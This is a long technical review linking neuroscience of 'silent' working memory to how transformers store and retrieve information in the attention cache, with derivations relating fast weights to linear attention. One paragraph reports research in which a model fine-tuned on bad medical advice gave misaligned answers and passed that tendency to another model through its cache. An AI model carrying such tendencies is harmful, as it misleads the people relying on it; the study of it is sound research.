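A decoder can fail because an item changes the activity only slightly. Suppose the best possible decoder would choose correctly between two options 52% of the time. With 500 trials, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points in either direction, so an experimenter usually couldn't distinguish the result from guessing. The 2-point advantage would reach twice the chance variation only with about 2,500 trials.

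Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, made this objection to the experiments of Wolff and colleagues. They reanalyzed the same EEG using the strength of alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) instead of the raw voltage, and could decode the supposedly silent item for parts of the delay. They also argued that the original analysis lacked statistical power, because a sustained voltage signal appeared in the sessions with the best decoding early in the delay. In a *Correction* (2022), they withdrew one statistical comparison from this second argument because they had subtracted a baseline that already contained traces of the memory, which created a spurious signal. The corrected analysis still shows the sustained signal for items that people needed later, but not for items they could forget.

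Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, tested the alpha explanation by having 28 people remember two items over delays of one or three seconds. If alpha waves maintain every remembered item, both items should stay decodable from them. In the three-second delay, the item due to be tested first was decodable almost until the end. The other item could not be decoded after about 1.7 seconds, yet people later answered correctly 79% of the time, compared with 80% after the one-second delay. Weng and colleagues conclude that alpha waves reflect which item has priority, and that the other item passes into a quiet store.

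Their data are less decisive about the quiet store. At the end of the long delay, the Bayes factor favored the absence of the second item from alpha waves by only 1.7 to 1. The first ping after the long delay did not reveal that item, although people still remembered it. The ping did reveal it after the short delay, but alpha waves also carried it then. This pattern would fit equally well with a synaptic trace that fades within a couple of seconds or a ping that only amplifies existing activity.

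A decoder can also fail because the code changes. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, found that the activity patterns for remembered locations changed over time while the relations among those patterns stayed the same. A decoder trained at one moment can therefore fail at another, even though the location is still encoded. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by training a separate decoder for each moment. Panichello and colleagues also trained classifiers only on Off states, in case those states used a different code, and still could not decode the location reliably. This rules out a strong alternative code that is the same in every Off state, but not one that differs from trial to trial.

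### What a ping does to the signal

A ping could make an item decodable just by making the recording less noisy. Suppose the activity for two items differs by one unit both before and after the ping, but the standard deviation of the noise falls from 10 units to 3. The best decoder's accuracy then rises from 52% to 57%. Over 500 trials, 52% would look like chance and 57% like a clear success, although the ping added no information and the memory was active all along.

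According to *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression* (2025), it is unsettled whether pings reactivate hidden networks or amplify activity too weak to detect. Decoders fail to transfer between the original activity and the ping response, but this does not settle the question, because weak activity during the delay could use a different code from activity during viewing.

One way to separate the two explanations is to vary the ping. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (*Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, 2025) found that a ping works better when it shares a feature with the remembered item, even a feature that the task doesn't require. If the ping only reduced noise uniformly, the match would not matter. The result therefore favors an effect on item-specific networks, but it doesn't show that those networks were silent, because a matching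 ping might work by boosting neurons that were already weakly active.

### Other regions and long-term memory

An item missing from one recording may be active elsewhere in the brain. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* reports human neurons that fell silent and later became active again. It lists several places that could have held the item in the meantime, including the parietal cortex, the prefrontal cortex, and synapses in the same region as the neurons. Panichello and colleagues' probe covered less than 4 millimeters of prefrontal cortex.

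Constantinidis and colleagues tested this by recording from prefrontal and parietal cortex together in seven sessions. The location preferences of prefrontal neurons weakened by 12% when the parietal neurons were in an Off state, and those of parietal neurons weakened by 30% when the prefrontal neurons were in one. The two regions therefore lose information together to some extent, but each kept most of its own while the other was in an Off state. An active copy in one region could thus preserve a memory through many of the other's Off states.

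Beukers and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the item might instead leave working memory and return from long-term episodic memory, which stores particular events. This is a problem for the synaptic account because both stores would be quiet during the delay, and a reminder could bring the item back from either. Rose and colleagues' best reply is that the magnetic pulse revived an item only while people might still need it, whereas a long-term memory should remain after the item stops being useful. However, relevance could also affect how easily people retrieve a long-term memory. Rose and colleagues even suggest calling the uncued item "prioritized" long-term memory, so the two accounts differ little.

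Some traces last longer than a task requires. In *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation*, Benozzo, Ferrucci and colleagues (2026) had monkeys compare the distances of two shapes from a reference point. The monkeys' judgments shifted toward the last distance from the previous trial. That earlier distance affected the prefrontal response to the next shape most strongly while the distance could not be decoded, and it became decodable again afterwards. The monkeys did not need this information for the new trial, so the result is better evidence that silent traces exist than that working memory depends on them.

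### The case for persistent firing

The strongest argument for persistent firing is that many reports of its absence may come from testing the wrong stimulus locations. Each recording site in the prefrontal cortex responds more strongly to some locations than to others. At the site with 253 units, Constantinidis and colleagues also examined a non-preferred location, where firing exceeded its earlier level in only one of the 60 windows. Someone who tested only that location would have concluded that there was no persistent activity.

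They also tested the claim that persistence is an artifact of averaging. If memories often lapsed across a whole population, combining neurons from different trials should hide the lapses and make decoding look much better than it is. Combining them improved decoding only slightly. The gain was just as large while the cue was still on the screen and while the monkeys were responding, so the fluctuations were not specific to memory.

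Persistent firing is also more closely linked to behavior than synaptic changes are. Constantinidis and colleagues cite experiments in which small errors in a monkey's eye movement matched variations in prefrontal firing during the delay. In their own recordings, Off states made errors more likely. A synapse can affect a decision only by changing which neurons fire. Constantinidis and colleagues accept that short-term synaptic changes may help restore firing after a lapse, but regard them as less effective than firing itself.

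Few researchers now defend either mechanism alone. Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, tested 50 people and found an active code for whichever memory they were about to use, distinct from the code for one they were keeping for later. Weng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. It is still unclear how long synapses can hold an item without help from neural activity. The Off states in monkeys don't test this well because they last only about a seventh of a second. With the 1.5-second time constant of the 2008 model, facilitation would lose only about 9% of its strength in that time. Gaps in activity that last for seconds have been found mainly in people, using scalp recordings, which are the most likely to miss weak activity.

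### What decoding can establish

Researchers also use the word "silent" in different ways. Benozzo and colleagues call a memory silent when it has no explicit code, even if there is neural activity, so whether a memory counts as silent depends partly on the decoder. In Barbosa and colleagues' reanalysis, a memory that seemed silent in the voltage was visible in alpha waves from the same electrodes. Failure to decode an item shows only that one method could not find it in one recording. To support a stronger conclusion, an experimenter has to show that the method would have detected a signal of plausible size.

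Decoding an item after a ping shows that the brain's state differed according to the item, but not which part of the state was responsible. *Premembering Experience* notes that the method is in principle sensitive to any change in how the system functions. *Pinging the brain to reveal the hidden attentional priority map using encephalography* used pings to reveal where people had learned over many trials to expect a target, which is not working memory. A ping can therefore expose a long-term habit, a recently strengthened synapse or weak ongoing activity.

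To find where the memory is stored, researchers would need to measure the synapses themselves, or change them during the delay without altering activity and see whether the memory changes. Wolff and colleagues call for more direct measurements of synaptic strength in awake animals.

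## What the attention cache stores and how it can be read

An engineer can copy every number in a transformer's attention cache, whereas neuroscientists have to infer the state of synapses from the activity of neurons. The cache has a separate entry for each token, so the engineer can also examine it one position at a time. It is harder to work out what the keys and values mean and which of them the model will use.

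### Following one pairing through the cache

A causal model computes the entry for "Ana" before it processes "10", so that entry can't contain Ana's code. The earliest token where the model can store the pairing is "10".

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced similar pairings through the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model places one copy of a label such as "first character", called the address, at the token for the drink and another, called the pointer, at the end of the question. The address helps form a key and the pointer helps form a query. Because the key and query match, attention fetches the content stored beside the address. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

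The table gives the layers where they located each step and what the step would look like for Ana and Ben.

| Layers | Position in the story | What the vector there contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Character and container | Labels for their order | "First name" at "Ana" |
| 33–38 | Drink | The labels of its character and container, plus its own | "First name" and "first code" at "10" |
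| 34–52 | End of the question | The label of the right drink | "First code" |
| After 56 | End of the question | The drink itself | "10" |

The best evidence for the labels is a patch between two stories that made the model give an answer that was wrong for both. The correct answer was coffee for the first story and tea for the second, which reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's residual vector from the second run into the first after layer 56, the model answered tea. When they copied it at layers 34–52, the model answered beer, the other drink in the first story. At those layers, the vector must have contained a reference to whichever drink came first, rather than the identity of a particular drink. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't show what goes wrong when the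 model fails.

### Why tools for the residual stream can reach the cache

Qasim and colleagues could rebuild a model's cache because fixed matrices compute each key and value from the residual vector. Written out for position i, the step is:

kᵢ = Rᵢ W_K norm(xᵢ) and vᵢ = W_V norm(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the residual vector, norm is the model's normalization step, and Rᵢ is a rotation that many models apply to keys and that depends only on the position. Any information about the text in the key and value was therefore already in xᵢ. A probe, lens or sparse autoencoder can in principle find it in the residual vector at the same layer and position, so researchers don't need separate tools for the cache.

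A particular tool may still miss the information. Researchers often apply a lens only at the current position, where the model is about to predict the next token. In the stories about drinks, the answer is stored at its own token and doesn't reach the current position until around layer 56.

Even searching every position one at a time can miss something. Prakash and colleagues added sentences about whether one character could see the other. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the vectors at only those sentences or only the question had no effect on the answer. Replacing both changed the answer, because only then did the address and the pointer match.

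A tool may also drop a component that varies little, even though attention relies on it. Suppose a residual vector has one component with a standard deviation of 10 and another with a standard deviation of 0.5. The smaller one accounts for only 0.25% of the variance, so an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the vector can leave it out with almost no increase in error. If the key matrix removes the large component and amplifies the small one, the missing component determines where the head attends.

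An attention head's queries and keys can have a very different geometry from the residual stream. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examines a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from a country to cities outside it. In 98% of 185 test sentences, the country's token attended more to the one foreign city than to any of the country's own four. The average cosine similarity between a country and its own cities is 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 between the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities. Someone who compared only the residual vectors would have wrongly predicted that the head attends more to the country's own cities.

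Before the question arrives, even a perfect decoder couldn't tell which cache entry will matter. After "Ben's code is 20", the model needs both Ben's code and the earlier one, because the question could be about either. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore distinguishes between retaining information, being able to reach it through attention, and using it. In its experiments, five models began to hallucinate much more often when about 90% of the cache was deleted, as the tokens containing the answer disappeared from every head. Other failures occurred even though the answer tokens survived.

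### How a query finds the right entry

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, were an early example of this kind of retrieval. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and predicts B next. This works because B's key contains information about A, just as the key at "10" must contain information about "Ana".

In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt reported that models mark paired items with binding identifiers, which are shared labels in the items' internal vectors. The order labels in the drink stories build on this idea. A prompt can also use examples to demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of each word. Todd and colleagues represented such tasks as function vectors. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) groups function vectors with other methods that change behavior by editing directions in the residual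 stream.

Order labels become unreliable in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." They describe three ways a model could determine what Tim loves. It could look up the fourth pair (the positional mechanism), look up the pair that contains Tim (the lexical mechanism), or follow a pointer to the word "tea" itself (the reflexive mechanism).

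To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the model a second list in which Ann came second and loved pie, and asked what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieved its answer, they copied the last token's residual vector from this run into the run about Tim. The model should now answer jam if it looks up the second pair in the original list, ale if it looks up Ann, and pie if it follows a pointer to "pie".

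The models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups of items, position determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the behavior of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, which relied more on the other two mechanisms there. A simulation that combined all three reproduced the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

A causal model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer "Whose code is 10?" The entry for "Ana" comes before the code, so its key can't contain information about 10. The model first has to retrieve a pointer to Ana from a later token.

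Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for these signals inside the queries and keys. They paired each query q with keys k that matched it in one respect, such as order, and with keys that didn't. Then they averaged the products qkᵀ over each set and took the difference:

ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

Anything the two sets share cancels out. A singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in a matrix by strength, then finds the few directions that account for the match. Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that described nine objects in nine boxes. In heads that attended to the right box, the order signal usually took up 2 or 3 of a key's 128 dimensions, and the object's identity took up 9 or 10.

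They then swapped these coordinates between the correct box's key and another box's key. Swapping either signal moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random sets of dimensions of the same size had almost no effect. Some of each attention score remained unexplained, and the method can find only properties that a researcher thinks to compare.

### Updating a memory that is never overwritten

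If a text later changes Ana's code from 10 to 30, the entry for 10 stays in the cache. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer can handle such updates by training small networks, with two attention layers of two heads each, on a version of a human working-memory test. Each step gives a symbol, one of two registers, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The network must indicate whether the symbol matches the one last stored in that register, and then follow the instruction.

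In the trained networks, keys determined which symbols were available later, and queries determined which register to read. Keys for ignored symbols received 0.4% of the attention in the second layer, compared with 86.8% for stored ones. When Soni and colleagues edited a stored symbol's key to resemble an ignored symbol's key, attention moved away from that symbol in every test.

The researchers also changed the register recorded in the key of the most recent symbol. Attention then returned to the symbol previously stored in the original register. The older symbol was still in the cache, and the network had "updated" its memory by attending to the newest match. A list of a cache's contents will therefore include outdated values beside current ones, and only the queries show which the model treats as current.

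Transformers don't always learn this strategy. Networks trained on an easier task, in which each register had its own symbols, didn't learn to select by register. On the full task, 5 of 20 networks reached perfect accuracy, while the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%, some without reliable gating. These networks had a tiny vocabulary and no feedforward layers, so the experiment shows that attention can learn this strategy, but not that large language models usually do.

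### Conclusions stored in advance

A model can also work out the consequences of a fact while reading and store them at later tokens. Li gave models an order's status and a rule that the order could be canceled only if it was pending. After a model had read the text, Li replaced only the cached keys and values for the status with those for a new status. On a scale where 0 means the model still decides based on the old status and 1 means it decides as if it had read the new one, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028. When Li also recomputed everything after the status, the model scored 1.0.

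To test whether the later entries only contained copies of the status, Li kept the status fixed and changed one token of the rule so that the correct decision flipped. Transferring the later entries from this run into the original reproduced the whole change in the decision, while transferring the entry for the changed token reproduced almost none of it. The entries for punctuation marks and line breaks held much of the stored conclusion.

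In Qwen3 and Llama models, the eight most influential positions accounted for 74–79% of the effect, and eight random positions accounted for at most 3.5%. The conclusion was less concentrated in Li's tests of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where the corresponding figures were 95% and 48%. Li's summary that the original field drives less than 1% of the decision also does not hold for every model, because editing that field alone had an effect of 0.137 in Mistral.

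Reading a fact correctly from the cache is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do. When Li inserted later entries from a run with the opposite conclusion, the model followed them even though they contradicted the status. Editing only the status worked when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning first, because it then read the status again. Li also found that later entries had less influence on questions that only ask the model to repeat a fact. Replacing the entry for "10" might therefore change the answer to "What is Ana's code?" without changing a decision the model had already based on the code. Appending a short correction to the text was a more reliable fix in Li's tests.

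### Traces of earlier processing

The same text can produce different caches if the model processes it differently. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

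Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding a vector for the forced word to the residual stream while the model read the sentence. Adding the vector at some layers near the middle made the model disown the word less often. Adding it after the forced reply didn't have this effect. Lindsey used a vector for a different word as a control. The text was the same each time, so the answer depended on how the model had processed the sentence. In a standard transformer, only the cache could have carried that difference to later tokens, although Lindsey changed the residual stream and not the cache directly.

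In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 tasks. They then had the original and fine-tuned versions of each model write replies using each other's caches. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the cache, while skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly didn't.

Harmful tendencies could also transfer through the cache. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the reply. Giving the fine-tuned models the original model's cache removed most of their habits and tendencies.

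Much of the effect came from a few tokens that had been the same in every training example, including the last token before the reply. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning leads the model to write something like a steering vector at those positions. Models fine-tuned with higher learning rates depended less on the cache. In one of the three models, Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 layers are recurrent, so for that model the exchange moved recurrent states as well as keys and values.

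### What attention patterns leave out

The simplest way to inspect attention is to plot its weights. *Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, warns against treating these weights as an explanation of the model's output. A large weight shows that a head read an entry, but not what information it retrieved or whether the answer depended on that information.

The word at a position can also be a poor guide to what its cache entry contains. In one text, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The head they were studying tends to link places that don't belong together, so it responded to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87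 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

A head may also do several unrelated jobs. Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the parts of long words and years that the model splits into two tokens. Luger and colleagues found that it attended strongly between the parts of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't noticed in the attention patterns.

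### Explaining a match through features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain why a query matches a key by breaking the attention score into parts. Leaving out normalization, rotation and scaling, the score before the softmax is

s = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual vectors at the two positions. A sparse autoencoder can approximate x_q as a sum of features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and x_k as a sum of features wⱼ with strengths bⱼ. The score then becomes

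s ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K wⱼ),

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features to the match.

Kamath and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the heads that fetched the name, a feature for the names of aunts and uncles contributed to the key at "Sally". When they removed this feature from the keys alone, in 3–10% of the model's heads, the model predicted other common aunts' names. They think they had to edit so many heads because later heads make up for ones that stop attending. On a multiple-choice question, they changed the model's answer by moving a "correct answer" feature from the keys of one option to those of another.

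The decomposition explains a score more directly than attention. The softmax normalizes scores across all positions, so a head may attend to "10" partly because its score for "20" is low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the parts of both scores, but they still have to look for such effects by hand. In the multiple-choice example, they also couldn't see how the model had worked out which answer was correct, because that information was in the part the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

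*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to a model further trained to have sparse attention, so there are fewer links to explain. In one example, features related to "large" and "opposite" account for a match.

Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on the output of an attention layer. These show what information the heads have brought to the current position, while the decomposition of scores shows why the heads attended to the positions they did. Using such autoencoders on a standard test where a model must choose between two names, researchers found evidence that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after the word "and". Earlier researchers had concluded that it tracks the names' positions. Kamath and colleagues considered this kind of autoencoder but trained theirs on the residual stream, because errors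 otherwise built up from layer to layer.

### Editing keys and values

Changing a key affects how strongly a head attends to an entry, while changing a value affects what the head reads from it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that adds vectors to the keys and values of selected tokens to make a model reason step by step. The method edits the cache only once because every later token reads the altered entries, whereas ordinary steering has to change the activations again for each new token.

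Keys seem harder to edit safely than values. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), adding a steering vector to both at full strength reduced coherence to 27%, so the method changes only the values. One likely reason is that keys are rotated according to their position, so the difference between two keys from different positions reflects both content and position. Editing values in the middle 12 of the model's 36 layers worked as well as editing them in all 36.

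Incorrect positions also reduce accuracy when an engineer joins caches from separate texts. On 200 questions that required facts from two passages, Qwen3-8B answered 84.5% correctly when the joined caches had the right positions and 78.0% when they didn't. Lee and colleagues' swaps suggest that key edits can be precise if they stay within a few well-chosen dimensions, but those tests measured attention, not the quality of the resulting text.

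### What compression dictionaries show about meaning

Engineers also break keys and values into components to save memory. *FAD-KV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each cached vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. The compressed cache stores only which atoms each vector uses and their weights. In one analysis, each vector in Llama-3.2-3B used 8 of 4,096 atoms.

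This method closely resembles a sparse autoencoder. Its results show that a few directions at a time can approximate keys and values well enough for the model to keep working, but not that each direction has a meaning. Training selects directions that minimize the squared reconstruction error, which doesn't favor a direction for "Ana" or "first code" over one that mixes unrelated properties. The dictionary can also leave out a small component that attention relies on, as long as the total error stays low.

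FAD-KV replaces unused atoms while the model generates text, so atom 1,000 may stand for one direction in one text and another in the next. This makes labels for the atoms harder to maintain. As with a probe, a researcher would also have to intervene on an atom to show that the model uses it.

A component with a clear label may carry only part of the information the model uses. In Li's experiments with the order status, one feature of a sparse autoencoder perfectly separated the two possible decisions, but roughly 10 to 30 features contributed to the effect on the model's output.

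## Fast weights and why linear attention is the same thing

Whereas an attention cache keeps every key and value separately, a recurrent layer adds them all into one matrix per head. In the simplest version, the matrix W starts at zero, and each token adds the product of its value and its key:

W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

The term v kᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. To read the memory, the head multiplies the matrix by a query:

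y_t = W_t q_t

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so W, the matrix of fast weights, is a single row. If Ana's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), then after the model reads "Ana's code is 10, Ben's code is 20", W is (10, 20). The query (1, 0) returns 10, and (0, 1) returns 20.

### Where the idea came from

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that brain theory had no way to express relations between active cells. If the cells for Ana, Ben, 10 and 20 are all active, their activity doesn't show who has which code. He proposed that synapses switch rapidly on and off depending on correlations between the cells' signals, so that the connections express the relation.

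Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection in a neural network two weights and added them together. The slow weight held long-term knowledge, while the fast one changed quickly and decayed toward zero. They trained a network on 100 random associations and then on five new ones, which damaged its recall of the first 100. When they retrained it on only 10 of those, recall of the other 90 at first improved almost as much, because all the associations shared the same weights. Both kinds of weight followed the same training signal at different speeds, so the network did not learn what to store.

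*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) uses two networks. A slow network takes the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network, and training adjusts only the slow one. The slow network has one output for each input and output unit of the fast layer. A fast layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs therefore requires 256 outputs from the slow network, rather than the 16,384 it would require if every fast weight had its own. Each fast weight changes by the product of the slow network's outputs for the two units it connects. The change to the whole weight matrix is the outer product v kᵀ, where k holds the outputs for the input units and v holds those for the output units.

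In one experiment, the fast network had one input meaning "Where is my car?" and an output for each of three parking slots. The slow network saw the correct slot for one time step, among random distracting inputs, and the driver came back after an unpredictable delay. Within 6,000 time steps, the system learned to link the question to the right slot for as long as the car stayed there. This version used a separate output for each fast weight. The product rule also worked on a simpler memory task, though it took up to 800 steps instead of 300. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, Schmidhuber's 1992 journal article, adds that a single weight may be enough to store a piece of temporary information that would otherwise occupy a whole unit.

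The connection to attention appeared in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016). At each step, their recurrent network added its own activity vector h to a decaying matrix:

A_t = λA_{t−1} + η h_t h_tᵀ

Here λ is the decay rate and η the strength of each write. Multiplying the matrix by the current vector h gives

A_t h = η Σᵢ λ^(t−i) hᵢ (hᵢ·h).

Multiplying the fast weight matrix by the current vector gives a sum of past vectors, each weighted by its age and its similarity to the current vector. The network therefore attends to its past without keeping a copy of any past vector.

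Ba and colleagues tested a network with fast weights on strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the right answer is 9, the digit that follows the first c. With 20 recurrent units, it failed on 1.8% of the strings, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, failed on 60.8% with the same number of units. The comparison favors fast weights, because that network's 20 units also come with a matrix of 400 numbers. With 100 units, neither network made any errors.

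### Taking the softmax out of attention

*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) derived the same kind of memory from the transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) pointed out that this memory was essentially the design from the early 1990s, which takes only a few lines to prove.

Let the keys so far be the columns of a matrix K_t and the values the columns of a matrix V_t. Together, these two matrices are the attention cache. Leaving out the scaling by √d, softmax attention computes

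y_t = V_t softmax(K_tᵀ q_t).

The product K_tᵀ q_t is a list of scores, one for each token so far. The softmax acts on these scores, so the model can't combine the keys and values before it has the query. Without the softmax, the formula becomes

y_t = V_t (K_tᵀ q_t).

The result of a matrix multiplication doesn't depend on how the factors are grouped, so this equals

y_t = (V_t K_tᵀ) q_t.

The bracket no longer contains the query. Written out token by token, it is

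V_t K_tᵀ = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ,

and each new token adds one term. If we call the bracket W_t, we have W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ and y_t = W_t q_t, which is the additive rule. Attention without the softmax and the fast-weight memory therefore give the same output for every input. Irie and Gershman trace this step back to a 1964 result about the perceptron, an early neural network. A perceptron can either keep a set of weights or keep its training examples and compare each new input with them, and the answers are the same.

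For a head of width 128, the first grouping takes 2 × 128 × t multiplications at token t, and the second takes 2 × 128² no matter how long the text is. The second therefore takes fewer multiplications after 128 tokens. Katharopoulos and colleagues report that their model generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer.

### The feature map and the normalizing term

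Unlike softmax weights, raw dot products needn't be positive or add up to 1. To restore both properties, Katharopoulos and colleagues passed the queries and keys through a function φ with positive outputs, called a feature map, and divided by the total score:

y_t = Σᵢ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ)·φ(q_t)) / Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)·φ(q_t)

The same regrouping works above and below the line. The model now carries a matrix and a vector z, the normalizing term:

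W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ

z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t)

y_t = W_t φ(q_t) / (z_t·φ(q_t))

Their feature map replaces each number x with x + 1 if x is positive and with eˣ otherwise. To resume such a model on another machine, an engineer has to copy z as well as W. Many later models leave z out. Schlag and colleagues warn that z keeps growing and may cause instability, and Irie and Gershman say models work without it in practice.

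### What happens when keys overlap

The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero, so neither person's query picks up the other's code. Now suppose that Ben's key is (0.6, 0.8), which has a dot product of 0.6 with Ana's. The memory becomes

W = 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16).

Ana's query returns 22. Ben's returns 0.6 × 22 + 0.8 × 16 = 26. Each answer is the right code plus 0.6 times the other person's code.

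A cache without the softmax would give the same wrong answers, because the read would still mix the separately stored entries. Ana's query scores 1 against Ana's key and 0.6 against Ben's, so the result is again 1 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22. The normalizing term doesn't remove the interference either. Without φ, z is (1.6, 0.8), and the answers become 13.75 and 16.25 instead of 10 and 20.

Two weights can store both codes correctly, since the matrix (10, 17.5) returns exactly 10 for Ana and 20 for Ben. Hinton and Plaut diagrammed such a network, with two inputs and one output. Each association confines the two weights to a line, and the solution is the point where the lines cross. The additive rule misses that point because it doesn't account for what the memory already returns. Schlag and colleagues proposed the delta rule, which does, as a remedy.

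The query (1, −0.75) also undoes the interference. It is orthogonal to Ben's key, so it returns 22 − 12 = 10. But this query depends on Ben's key as well as Ana's, so in a long text the model would need to account for every other key.

Schlag and colleagues derive a capacity limit from this. A space with 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 orthogonal keys, but a text of 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 writes. If all keys and values pointed in random directions and had equal lengths, the interference from 1,000 other items would be about √(1,000/128) = 2.8 times as large as the value the head was retrieving. A wider feature map raises the limit but also makes the matrix larger.

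### What the softmax adds

With a softmax, the model can suppress an unwanted item by making the query longer. If Ana's query is (10, 0), the scores are 10 for Ana's key and 6 for Ben's, so the attention weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the answer is 10.2. In linear attention, the same query returns 220, ten times the old answer. With the normalizing term and no feature map, the answer stays at 13.75.

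Irie and Gershman conclude that an unlimited cache is more powerful than a fixed matrix only if the model can pick out single items this sharply. They also report that transformers still beat fast-weight models by a large margin on tasks that require precise retrieval, which is one reason to build hybrid models.

*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) separately tested the two parts of softmax, the exponential and the division by the total, in language models with about 300 million parameters. Replacing the division with a simple rescaling of the output vector left performance unchanged. Replacing the exponential with a feature map that sets negative numbers to zero made performance significantly worse.

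### Why softmax attention needs a growing store

To reproduce softmax attention with a fixed-size matrix, a feature map would have to satisfy φ(q)·φ(k) = exp(q·k). The exponential is an infinite sum:

exp(q·k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2 + (q·k)³/6 + …

For keys with two numbers, the squared term contains

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)² = q₁²k₁² + 2q₁q₂k₁k₂ + q₂²k₂².

This is the dot product of (q₁², √2 q₁q₂, q₂²) with the corresponding vector for k. The squared term therefore needs features made from pairs of numbers, the cubed term needs triples, and so on without end. Katharopoulos and colleagues rule out an exact linear version for this reason.

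Mongaras and Larson describe softmax attention, apart from its denominator, as a sum of infinitely many recurrent networks, one for each power of the query-key dot product. Linear attention is the network for the first power. For a head of width 128, its state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. The state for the second power has 128² × 128, or about 2.1 million, and the state for the tenth has about 1.5 × 10²³. Many entries repeat, so the states could be smaller, but they would still grow very quickly with the power.

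In their tests, the sum up to the tenth power performed almost exactly like the softmax. They added up powers of the dot products directly, since no computer could hold the larger states. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which higher powers improve accuracy but require a much larger state. The high powers matter most for large scores, which sharp selection depends on. At a score of 10, the terms up to the tenth power supply only 58% of exp(10).

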